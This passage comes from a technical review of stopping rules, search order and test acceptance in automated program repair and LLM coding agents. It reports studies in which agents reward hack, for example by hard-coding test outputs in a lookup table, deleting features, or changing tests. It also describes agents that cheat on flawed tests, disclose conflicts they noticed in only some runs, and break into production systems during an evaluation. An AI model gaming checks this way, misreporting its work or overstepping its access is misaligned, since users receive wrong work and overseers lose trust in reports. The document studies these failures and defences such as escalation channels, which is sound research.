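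Even so, the orders worked fairly well for the 19 bugs that had a correct patch in the standard space. The first passing patch was correct for 11 of these bugs with SPR's hand-written order and for 15 with Prophet's learned one. But the space contained no correct patch for the other 50 bugs. Over all 69 bugs, SPR found a passing patch for 38, and its first passing patch was wrong for 27 of those 38.

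Larger spaces made matters worse:

| | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| SPR: correct patch first | 11 | 7 |
| SPR: wrong patch first | 7 | 9 |
| SPR: nothing found in 12 hours | 1 | 8 |
| Prophet: correct patch first | 15 | 6 |
| Prophet: wrong patch first | 4 | 11 |
| Prophet: nothing found in 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

Part of the cause is blocking, in which a wrong patch that passes the tests ranks ahead of the correct one. The php bugs isolate this effect. Allowing new kinds of comparison in conditions, such as "less than", did not add correct patches to the search space for any more php bugs, and Prophet still found a passing patch every time. But the number of php bugs for which its first patch was correct fell from 10 to 7. In Rubinstein and Salant's theory, the added patches could only replace the existing choice, and in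 three cases a wrong one replaced a correct patch.

Time is the other cause. With 2,000 candidate statements to edit per program instead of 200, SPR found no patch for 6 php bugs, up from 1. The number of bugs for which its first patch was correct fell from 9 to 5, even though blocking affected one fewer bug.

The php project had 8,471 tests, while the other seven programs had between 12 and 773. In the standard search space, SPR found 197 patches for php bugs that passed the tests, and 15 of them were correct. For the other programs, it found 2,558 passing patches, of which 8 were correct. For three php bugs, only correct patches passed the tests.

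Strong tests also made the order matter less. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per bug and stops at the first correct one. For php, which had the stronger tests, this developer would find a correct patch for 10 bugs using SPR's order and 11 using Prophet's, compared with averages of 9.1 and 10.4 if the same patches were shuffled. For the other programs, the developer would find a correct patch for 4 bugs using SPR's order and 5 using Prophet's, compared with averages of 2.7 and 2.1 after shuffling.

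### Repairs by language models

Most passing patches from recent language models are correct. BRIEF is a method that gives a repair agent an explicit plan before it writes any code. According to *BRIEF* (2026), an agent running GPT-6-Luna on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, produced passing patches for 74 bugs without the method, and 59 were correct. With the method, 336 passed and 256 were correct. The share of passing patches that were correct fell only slightly, from 80% to 76%, but the number of wrong ones grew from 15 to 80 because many more patches passed.

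In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed, then write tests to catch them. They also loosened tests that would have rejected valid alternatives. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Estimates for earlier agents were lower. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches failed once the researchers ran all the available tests.

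These mistakes look different from the old deletions. In one task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be passed as text, and the original tests only used text passwords. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed those tests but didn't convert other kinds of password to text.

When several patches pass, systems commonly rank them by majority vote or ask a language model to judge. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that voting favors whatever the underlying model is biased towards. In the Django task, for example, a vote among the study's 30 agents would probably have chosen the mistake that 25 patches shared.

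Voting can still do better than a random choice. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, pooled patches from six leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. For 443 of the 500 tasks, the pool contained at least one patch that solved the task. The best single entry solved 396, and choosing at random would have solved 388. Their method, which runs no tests, favours edits that recur across several patches and sometimes combines them. It solved 426. They argue that a selector relying on test results is also vulnerable to any exploits that pass the tests. But they counted a task as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's official tests, and their pool included entries whose scores Yu and colleagues had cut by 12 to 17 percentage points. Some of the 426 are therefore probably wrong.

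Ranking candidates by how natural the code looks has also worked. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) measured how much more predictable a patch made the code to a language model. The paper reports that ranking passing patches for Defects4J bugs by this measure put a correct patch first 49% more often than an earlier ranking tool did. Ranking candidates this way before testing also let an older repair system test an average of 24 fewer patches.

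*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) generated 200 patches per bug and found that 89.6% of the correct ones were among the first 30. This may only mean that many of the bugs were easy. If a model fixes a bug on one attempt in ten, its first correct patch will usually come early, even if later attempts are just as likely to succeed.

Agents also write their own tests to choose between patches. Benchmarks usually judge such a test by whether it fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that a test that does both may still accept other wrong patches or reject other correct ones.

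### Cost, simplicity, human likeness and side effects

A search that tries the easiest plans first will reach an exploit before an honest solution whenever faking a result takes less work than achieving it. Kali's results give a rough idea of how often this happens with weak tests. Its deletions are about the simplest edits available, and for 24 of the 27 bugs where one passed, it found no correct patch. A search that tried all of Kali's edits before anything else would have returned a wrong patch for each of those 24. Trying the easiest plans first is safer when the harmless plan is also the easiest, as with adjusting the curtains to light a room.

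Trying the shortest plans first is different, because a short program can take a long time to run and a long one can take little effort to write. This order gets better at avoiding memorised answers as the number of tests grows. With three tests of `is_prime`, a program that compares the input with 7 and 11 is shorter than one that searches for divisors. With a thousand varied inputs, a list of the expected answers would be far longer than the divisor search, so the divisor search would come first. Adding tests gives no such protection against exploits whose length does not depend on the number of tests, such as deleting a feature or redefining equality so that every comparison is true, each of which takes one line. More tests can rule out the deletion only if some of them use the deleted feature, and they can rule out the redefined equality only if they run where the program cannot interfere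 with them.

An order based on human examples has the best evidence, at least for code. Human developers rarely fix a bug by removing the feature, so a ranking learned from their patches ranks deletions low. This order still puts an exploit first when it looks like good code, as the Django patches probably did, or when the correct solution is unusual. The benefit may be smaller for current models than it was for Prophet. A language model has already learned to write code like people do, so its wrong patches are more likely to be convincing.

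When a search tries plans with few side effects first, the order depends on what the designer counts as a side effect. If the count includes changes to test files, plans that tamper with the tests move down the list. But deleting a security check changes only one line, so it counts as a small change by lines or files, and a hard-coded answer may change nothing else. The order can also put legitimate fixes later, because some bugs need changes in several places. In another Django task that Yang and colleagues describe, the correct fix had to change two separate parts of the program, and none of the six candidate patches completed both changes.

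A search can combine these orders, for example by ranking plans on similarity to human work and using side effects to break ties. However, each ranking is another score with its own flaws, and an exploit that scores well on all of them will still come first.

### Misstated formal problems

In formal mathematics, an almost perfect acceptance test can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, mechanically checks every step of a proof, but it cannot check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If the translation leaves out a condition, a prover may settle the literal statement without solving the intended problem.

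Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) documented several such cases in *h1*. They built a simple system that keeps a language model working on a Lean problem until a checker accepts a proof, or in some cases a disproof. They ran it on 236 problems listed as open, and it settled eight. It also produced short disproofs of statements that turned out to be mistranslations, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition. Grigori Perelman proved the real conjecture in the early 2000s, so the disproof must have relied on the omission.

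Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof that settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The conjecture is about extending certain sets of numbers, working with remainders after division by some number v. The existing Lean statement of the conjecture had a very small slip that allowed v to be 0. That case is fairly easy and has the opposite answer, so a prover could have settled the formal statement and got the real question wrong. Alexeev and Mixon noticed the slip and, as a precaution, proved extra facts that would have exposed further errors in the translation into Lean.

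Both statements came from a collection started by Google DeepMind that now has 7,559 formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the collection, reports that contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations in it. An audit of a 100-statement sample found at least 14 that did not match the original mathematics. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove, so these eleven would not have helped a prover cheat. Three weakened the claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut.

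A flaw in the statement does not always produce an exploit. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 at first included an assumption by mistake, but the AI system Aristotle found a proof that did not use it. Sometimes the original problem is unclear. When AI systems settled Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, the published wording was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Lean could confirm the proof but not which reading of the problem was right.

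For a famous open problem, the intended proof is probably long and hard, while a counterexample that exploits a missing condition may take a few lines. A search that tries easy arguments first is likely to find such a counterexample before it finds a real proof. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures take advantage of this by regularly running automated provers on the whole collection. The results they inspect mostly reveal mistranslations, which they then correct. A designer of a repair system could similarly run Kali's deletions first, treat any that pass as a reason to inspect the tests, and start the real search only after fixing the gaps.

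## When to stop and when to give up

A system usually works through many tasks without knowing how hard each one is, so a run of failures is evidence that the current task is hard. Correct plans are rare on hard tasks, but plans that exploit flaws in the test may be as common as on easy ones. A plan that passes on the tenth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first. This wouldn't apply if the attempts were independent and the task's difficulty were already known, because earlier failures would then add no information.

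### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent can't tell which is which. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct plan that passes the test and a 2% chance of producing an exploit that passes. On a hard task, the chances are 1% and 2%. All other attempts fail, and the agent returns the first plan that passes.

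Each attempt finishes about half of the remaining easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones, so the tasks still running are soon nearly all hard. For 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are easy | Correct plans returned | Exploits returned | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 255.0 | 20.0 | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 124.9 | 14.5 | 90% |
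| 3 | 20% | 62.3 | 11.7 | 84% |
| 4 | 11% | 32.2 | 10.2 | 76% |
| 5 | 6% | 17.7 | 9.4 | 65% |
| 6 | 3% | 10.7 | 8.8 | 55% |
| 7 | 1% | 7.2 | 8.5 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.1 | 7.6 | 35% |

The last column levels off at one third, which is the share of passes that are correct on hard tasks alone.

If an exploit harms the user as much as a correct plan helps, an attempt is worth making only while it is more likely to return a correct plan than an exploit. The sixth attempt is the last that meets this condition, and it barely does, so the agent should give up after six failures even if attempts use no time or compute. It then returns about 503 correct plans and 75 exploits. An agent that never gave up would return 647 correct plans and 353 exploits, so the extra attempts would add 145 correct plans and 278 exploits.

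The right limit on attempts depends on how the loss from an exploit compares with the gain from a correct plan. If the loss is twice the gain, the agent should give up after four attempts, and if it is four times the gain, after three. At 13 times, the agent should not try at all. If the loss is less than half the gain, the agent should never give up. These limits ignore the cost of computing. If each attempt also uses computing worth 1% of the gain, the limit when the loss equals the gain falls from six attempts to five.

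An attempt limit is a rough substitute for knowing which tasks are hard. An agent that knew this would refuse the hard tasks and keep trying on the easy ones until a plan passed. If we subtract one correct plan for each exploit, this policy would yield a net 462 correct plans per 1,000 tasks, compared with 428 for the six-attempt limit.

The agent could also learn how hard a task is by making more attempts after the first pass. On an easy task, about five of the next ten would pass. On a hard one, there is a 74% chance that none would. A first-attempt pass followed by ten failures is therefore suspicious, but an agent that stops at the first pass never sees those failures.

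### Why this holds more generally

*Mining or Synthesis?*, the source of the earlier formula for wrong passes, also proves that trust falls with each failure when tasks vary in difficulty. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the false acceptance rate. If the test passes every correct plan, the chance that an attempt passes is s = p + f(1 − p).

1. The chance that the first pass comes at attempt N is s(1 − s)^(N−1).
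2. Each extra failure multiplies this by 1 − s, which is smaller for tasks with a larger p. Failures therefore make it likelier that p is low.
3. The share of passing plans that are wrong, f(1 − p)/s, is higher when p is low.

The expected share of wrong plans among first passes therefore rises with N, and how far depends on the hardest tasks. In the example above, it levels off at two thirds because even hard tasks have some correct passes. If the mix includes tasks that the model has practically no chance of solving, almost all very late passes are wrong.

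The proof assumes that f is the same for every task. If exploits became rarer on hard tasks at the same rate as correct plans, a late pass would be as trustworthy as an early one. Something similar can happen to a lesser degree. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, which would make trust in late passes fall more slowly.

### Measured attempt limits

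Stroebl and colleagues measured the best attempt limit in 2024, using models that are now old. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval and put them in 1,000 random orders. For every limit up to 200, they calculated the average reward from returning the first program that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1, a wrong one received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and returning nothing earned 0. They deducted nothing for additional attempts.

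When the penalty for a wrong program was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At high enough penalties the best limit was zero, meaning a user would have done better not to use the model. The researchers attributed these low limits to the distribution of task difficulty, which had two peaks. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the remaining tasks.

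The share of passing programs that were wrong climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. The best limits on attempts were therefore much higher for those models, especially when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They also built a model with two types of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have an 87% chance of success per attempt. The rest are hard, with a 13% chance. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. The share of passing programs that are correct falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two attempts if neither program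 passes. If the harm is ten times the benefit, almost none of the language models they studied was worth using for even one attempt.

*Mining or Synthesis?* reports the same trend in a newer model. Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, gave up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a checker compared the final answers with a reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 accepted answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. They rejected 28% of the accepted answers when the first two attempts had produced one pass and one failure, 35% when the first pass came on attempt three or four, and 49% when it came on attempts five to eight.

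With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% probably isn't. Since the checker had the reference answers, most of the rejected solutions presumably reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Such errors matter in a proof or in training data, but less to someone who only needs the number. In larger samples, the rejection rates of two language-model judges also rose, but they were much lower, going from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other. A designer who relied on these judges to choose an attempt limit would set it too high.

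A common way to save computing time is to stop each search at its first pass, and the system can then spend the unused attempts on tasks it hasn't solved yet. In Iyengar's simulation on programming-contest problems, this raised the share of tasks solved by 0.56 percentage points on average. But a pass is least trustworthy on the unsolved tasks. Iyengar's measure counts a wrong program and no program equally as failures, so it doesn't penalise any exploits that the extra attempts returned. There were probably few, because the contest tests rarely accepted wrong programs.

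When the test gives a score, a designer who allows more attempts can also require a higher score from each plan. Iyengar's planner set how strictly a language-model judge filtered an agent's patches. It used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more, because a wrong rejection matters less when more attempts follow.

### When only exploits can pass

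An early pass doesn't show that the solution is valid if the test is broken and the exploit is easy to find. On ImpossibleBench's altered tasks, every pass is an exploit, so an attempt limit can only reduce the number of chances to cheat.

Zhong and colleagues normally let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. They compared this with allowing only one submission. Multiple submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary software repair tasks from 80% to 83%. They also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% on altered versions of the tasks, where the tests required two incompatible results.

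Five points is a small increase for so many extra chances. If every submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have led to cheating on 98% of tasks. Whether an agent cheated evidently depended much more on the model and the task than on how many times it could submit. A limit of one submission would therefore have prevented little of the cheating.

If an exploit does as much harm as a correct plan does good, multiple submissions are better on these averages unless more than three in eight tasks have broken tests. If an exploit does four times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 13%. Both thresholds assume that every pass on an ordinary task is correct, and they would be lower if some were not.

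Studies differ on whether models cheat more on easy or hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, and suggested that even a shortcut may require time to understand a large codebase. In Gui's tests, cheating clustered on the hardest problems, possibly because the problems in these tests had honest solutions, so a model that could solve the easy ones had little reason to cheat on them.

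### Handing the task back

Letting the agent stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect than limiting its submissions. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the software tasks with conflicting tests, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell relatively little.

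The original instructions already told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so the improvement seems to have come from giving them a specific action to take. Instructions also mattered. On short programming puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and not to shape its code around the tests. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

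Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a similar option on newer models, using tests that were faulty by accident. All nine programming problems could be solved honestly, but their checkers rejected some valid answers or contained bad test data. Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, a written policy against changing tests or hard-coding answers, both, or neither. Eight models each made 45 runs per condition.

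| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

A short instruction against reward hacking, without the tool or the policy document, reduced the rate to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy document, only two of the eight models reward hacked, both of them Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with either alone than with neither.

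Gomez found no sign that agents give up too readily when they are allowed to. Agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. With both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a defect in just over half of its runs but solved as many problems as before. Its runs with a report were also longer than those without one. The reports were useful in themselves, since 99.4% identified a real defect.

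Gomez excluded six models that rarely hacked to begin with, so these percentages don't describe models in general. Nine problems are also a small sample, and their hacking rates without intervention ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

AI agents with no safe way to give up have already caused serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. The 198 tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation's tasks but 93% of the agents' discussion on a channel they had improvised to coordinate. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident.

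Without such an option, models are poor at judging when to stop. Gomez cites a study in which Luo and colleagues gave 13 models tasks they could not resolve. Most stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and stopped promptly even less often.

### Telling the agent what counts as success

Designers often tell an agent the stopping rule, which can change the plans it proposes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test, which they could report instead of cheating. 7% of agents running GPT-5.6-Luna cheated when working alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 in a group that wasn't given the sentence and worked in teams but had seen no earlier work.

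For the two task types, the sentence made an exploit more likely on each attempt. An attempt limit based on the agent's earlier behaviour would then be too high.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) also told agents that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. The 20 simple Python tasks each had four sound tests and one that contradicted the instructions. In one, the agent had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

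Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of seven models cheated in the 280 runs that followed, even though the acceptance rule stayed in place. This suggests that many agents had read "accepted when all tests pass" as overriding the instructions. Ozer and Nti added this condition after the planned experiment. The tasks were also very simple, so the added sentence may work less well in large codebases.

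Failure itself may also push agents towards cheating, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing honest code from six teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work. In one condition, Ozer and Nti put agents under pressure from repeated failure, but the effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

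No single way of giving up works for all models because they differ so much. Claude Opus 4.1 made little use of the option to give up in ImpossibleBench, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's runs where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. An attempt limit works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, but it doesn't protect against an exploit on the first attempt. To guard against that, the designer has to rely on the agent to hand the task back or on someone to inspect the plan.

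### Stopping when another draw costs more than it gains

When the test gives a score, some passing plans score higher than others, and the system has to decide when the best one so far is good enough. The economist Martin Weitzman published a solution to a version of this problem in 1979. In his version, named after Pandora's box, a searcher pays to open boxes containing unknown rewards and can stop at any time and keep the best reward found.

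For a language model, each box is another draw from the same proposal distribution. Let X be the score of the next draw, c its cost in the same units, and y the best score so far. Another draw raises the best score by max(X − y, 0), which is zero if the new plan is no better. The average gain shrinks as y rises, and at some value z it exactly equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where E denotes the average over possible draws. This z is the reservation value. The best rule is to keep drawing until a score reaches z and then return that plan. It resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the searcher calculates the aspiration level from the cost of searching.

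If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain is (1 − z)²/2, so z = 1 − √(2c). If each draw subtracts c = 0.005 from the payoff, z = 0.9 and the search takes ten draws on average. If c = 0.00005, z = 0.99 and the search takes 100 draws on average. The rule is therefore more selective when c is smaller.

The reservation value also determines whether to search at all, because it equals the average score of the returned plan minus the average cost of finding it. At z = 0.9, the returned plan scores 0.95 on average and ten draws cost 0.05, which leaves 0.9. If handing the task to a human were worth 0.95, the system should hand it over when a draw costs 0.005 but search when a draw costs 0.00005.

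When boxes differ, Weitzman's rule also sets the search order. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once the best reward so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation value. This order favours sources that occasionally score very high. Suppose a steady model always scores 0.6, while an erratic one scores 1 on a tenth of its draws and 0 on the rest, and each draw costs 0.01. The steady model's reservation value is 0.59 and the erratic one's is 0.9. The rule therefore draws only from the erratic model until it scores 1, so the system returns an exploit every time if those perfect scores come from exploits.

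Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher sees each plan's true value. Another draw can then never make the result worse, so the rule can recommend an almost endless search when draws take almost no effort. The agent with easy and hard tasks relies on a flawed test, so another draw can end its search on an exploit. It should therefore give up after six attempts, even if further attempts would take no effort.

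An inflated score ends a Weitzman search immediately. The risk of returning an exploit grows as the stopping rule becomes more selective, as it does with Simon's rising aspiration levels. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 1, and the other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exploits then make up about 1% of returned plans with a threshold of 0.9, 9% with a threshold of 0.99, and 50% with a threshold of 0.999.

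### Learning the threshold during the search

A system rarely knows in advance how a model's scores will be distributed for a new request. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, designed a version of Weitzman's rule that estimates the distribution as it goes:

1. Generate a minimum number of responses and score them with a reward model.
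2. Fit a curve to the scores above the median, to estimate how likely even higher scores are.
3. Use this to estimate the score that only 1% of responses would exceed, as a benchmark.
4. Convert scores into utilities relative to the benchmark, with a maximum of 1 for any response that reaches it.
5. Calculate a stopping threshold that errs on the high side while the estimate is uncertain, and stop if the best response so far reaches it. Otherwise, generate another response and repeat from step 2.

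The conversion in step 4 is necessary because reward models' scores fall in very different ranges for different requests. A score that is excellent for one request may be mediocre for another, so a fixed threshold would stop some searches too early and others too late.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 requests, using two reward models and four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For every combination, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. They compared the method with best-of-n, which fixes the number of responses in advance. Their method reached the same average quality with 15 to 35% fewer responses, and the savings were largest at the strictest quality targets. When both methods used the same number of responses on average, its best response beat best-of-n's more than 54% of the time in most cost settings, counting ties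 as half a win.

Most of these savings come from requests where a high score appears early, and a response can get that score by exploiting the reward model. Once the minimum number of responses has been generated, the search ends at any response that reaches the estimated benchmark, however it got its score. The cap on utility doesn't prevent this, because it only makes a wildly inflated score count the same as a very good one. Kalayci and colleagues judged quality with the same reward models that controlled the search, so their results can't be used to tell how often it stopped early on an overrated response.

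## Search that learns from failed attempts

After a failure, coding agents usually read the error messages and write the next plan to fix what went wrong, so each attempt depends on the earlier ones. This usually makes a correct plan more likely, but it can also make an exploit more likely. For example, an agent that reads "expected true for 11" can use it to fix the bug or to hard-code the answer for 11.

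The proposal distribution therefore changes during the search. Let μₕ be the distribution after a history h of earlier plans and test results, and let sₕ be the chance that the next plan passes. The earlier limit still holds for each draw, so the test makes no plan more than 1/sₕ times as likely as it was under μₕ. But nothing limits how far μₕ has moved from the starting distribution.

Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of producing a correct plan, and the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing an exploit that passes. Ten independent attempts would return a correct plan 9.5% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. If the AI instead learns more about the tests from each failure, and this doubles the chance of an exploit on the next attempt while the chance of a correct plan stays at 1%, the chance of an exploit reaches 51% by the tenth attempt. The whole search then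 returns a correct plan 9% of the time and an exploit 67% of the time. That is over 660 times the chance of an exploit on the first attempt. Independent sampling could have raised that chance by a factor of at most 91, however many attempts it made.

If the feedback had instead doubled the chance of a correct plan, the search would mostly have returned correct plans. Real agents may also be much slower to learn to cheat than in this example. In ImpossibleBench, allowing ten submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate by only five percentage points.

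### Chains, trees and populations

Adaptive searches differ mainly in which earlier plan they build on and which plan they return. In the simplest, the agent repeatedly edits its latest plan and runs the tests. It returns the last plan, even if an earlier one scored higher.

A common variation keeps the best plan found so far. Once an exploit has the top score, only a higher-scoring plan can replace it, so no plan can replace an exploit with a perfect score.

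Tree search can return to any earlier plan and start a new branch from it. AIDE, a tree search for code, usually debugs or improves the highest-scoring plan, but it can also draft a new one. The agent sees only the path that led to the plan it is editing, so other branches can't mislead it directly. But if a plan gets the top score by exploiting the scoring method, the search will still usually edit that plan next.

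Evolutionary search keeps a whole population of plans. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the usual loop:

1. Choose one or more parent programs from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put the parent's code, the task and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Have a language model write a changed version.
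4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score, and go back to step 1.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Many systems also split the pool into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that variants of one early success don't fill the whole pool.

Selecting parents by score amplifies exploits in every generation. In the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used, 70% of parents come from the top-scoring fifth of the pool, so a program there is 3.5 times as likely to become a parent as it would be in a uniform draw. Suppose an exploit always scores in the top fifth, its descendants all inherit it, and each generation replaces the last. An exploit that starts in 1% of a large pool would then spread to 3.5%, 12%, 43% and 79% of it over four generations. Each island in their experiments held at most five programs,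 so the top fifth of a full island was a single program, and one exploit could fill it.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far adaptive searches drift from what the user wanted. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

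They compared AIDE with Linear, which follows a single chain, and Autoresearch, which follows a chain but keeps the best plan so far. All four authors work at the company Weco AI, and three of them also co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. Their results don't consistently favour it:

- With Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, all three strategies had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points.
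- With Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, AIDE had the highest hidden pass rate and Autoresearch the largest gap.
- With OpenCode, running various other models, AIDE had the largest gap, and the other two strategies had higher hidden pass rates.

Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most of these combinations, so a user who saw only those results could not have told good programs from bad ones. The choice of strategy mattered less than the model, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

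More search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started smaller than OpenCode's and grew in the later steps. It also grew with the AIDE and Linear strategies but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The worst cases remained severe throughout, often became worse, and were more severe on larger tasks. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

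In one run, where the task was to write a C compiler, AIDE replaced a real solution with an exploit. An early step produced a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because of its higher visible score.

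Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts failed when a hidden test combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate cheating, although it still counts as an exploit here.

Part of the gap also comes from the hidden tests themselves. The researchers tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. The compiler had never been optimised against SpecBench, yet it still showed a gap of 14.5 points, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The hidden tests include 61 of these, while the visible tests cover only ordinary language features. AIDE's median gap on the same task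 was much larger, at 55 points.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. It made little difference on several other tasks, possibly because the agents couldn't get the features to work together even when they could see the tests.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, followed searches for 100 steps as agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was each program's speed in isolation, but the real goal was to train whole AI models faster. The share of tasks with a gain in the visible score but none in training speed rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Not all of these gains were exploits, because a real improvement to one small component may not speed up training. The team also had agents review their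 own search history for reward hacking. How well this worked varied with how often the agents did the reviews, but with no consistent pattern. On a second set of tasks, some versions of the review made reward hacking more common.

### Exploits that take over a population

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini. For each task, the model also wrote 8,000 programs independently from the task description alone.

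In one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The best evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent one by scheduling only 3 of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

The best of the 8,000 independent programs scored lower than programs that used this exploit, so none of the 8,000 can have used it. If the exploit's true rate in independent attempts were above about one in 2,700, at least one of them would probably have used it. The exploit was therefore at least roughly 900 times as common in the worst run as in independent attempts. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program in first place, but a user who pooled the runs and kept the highest-scoring program would have received one.

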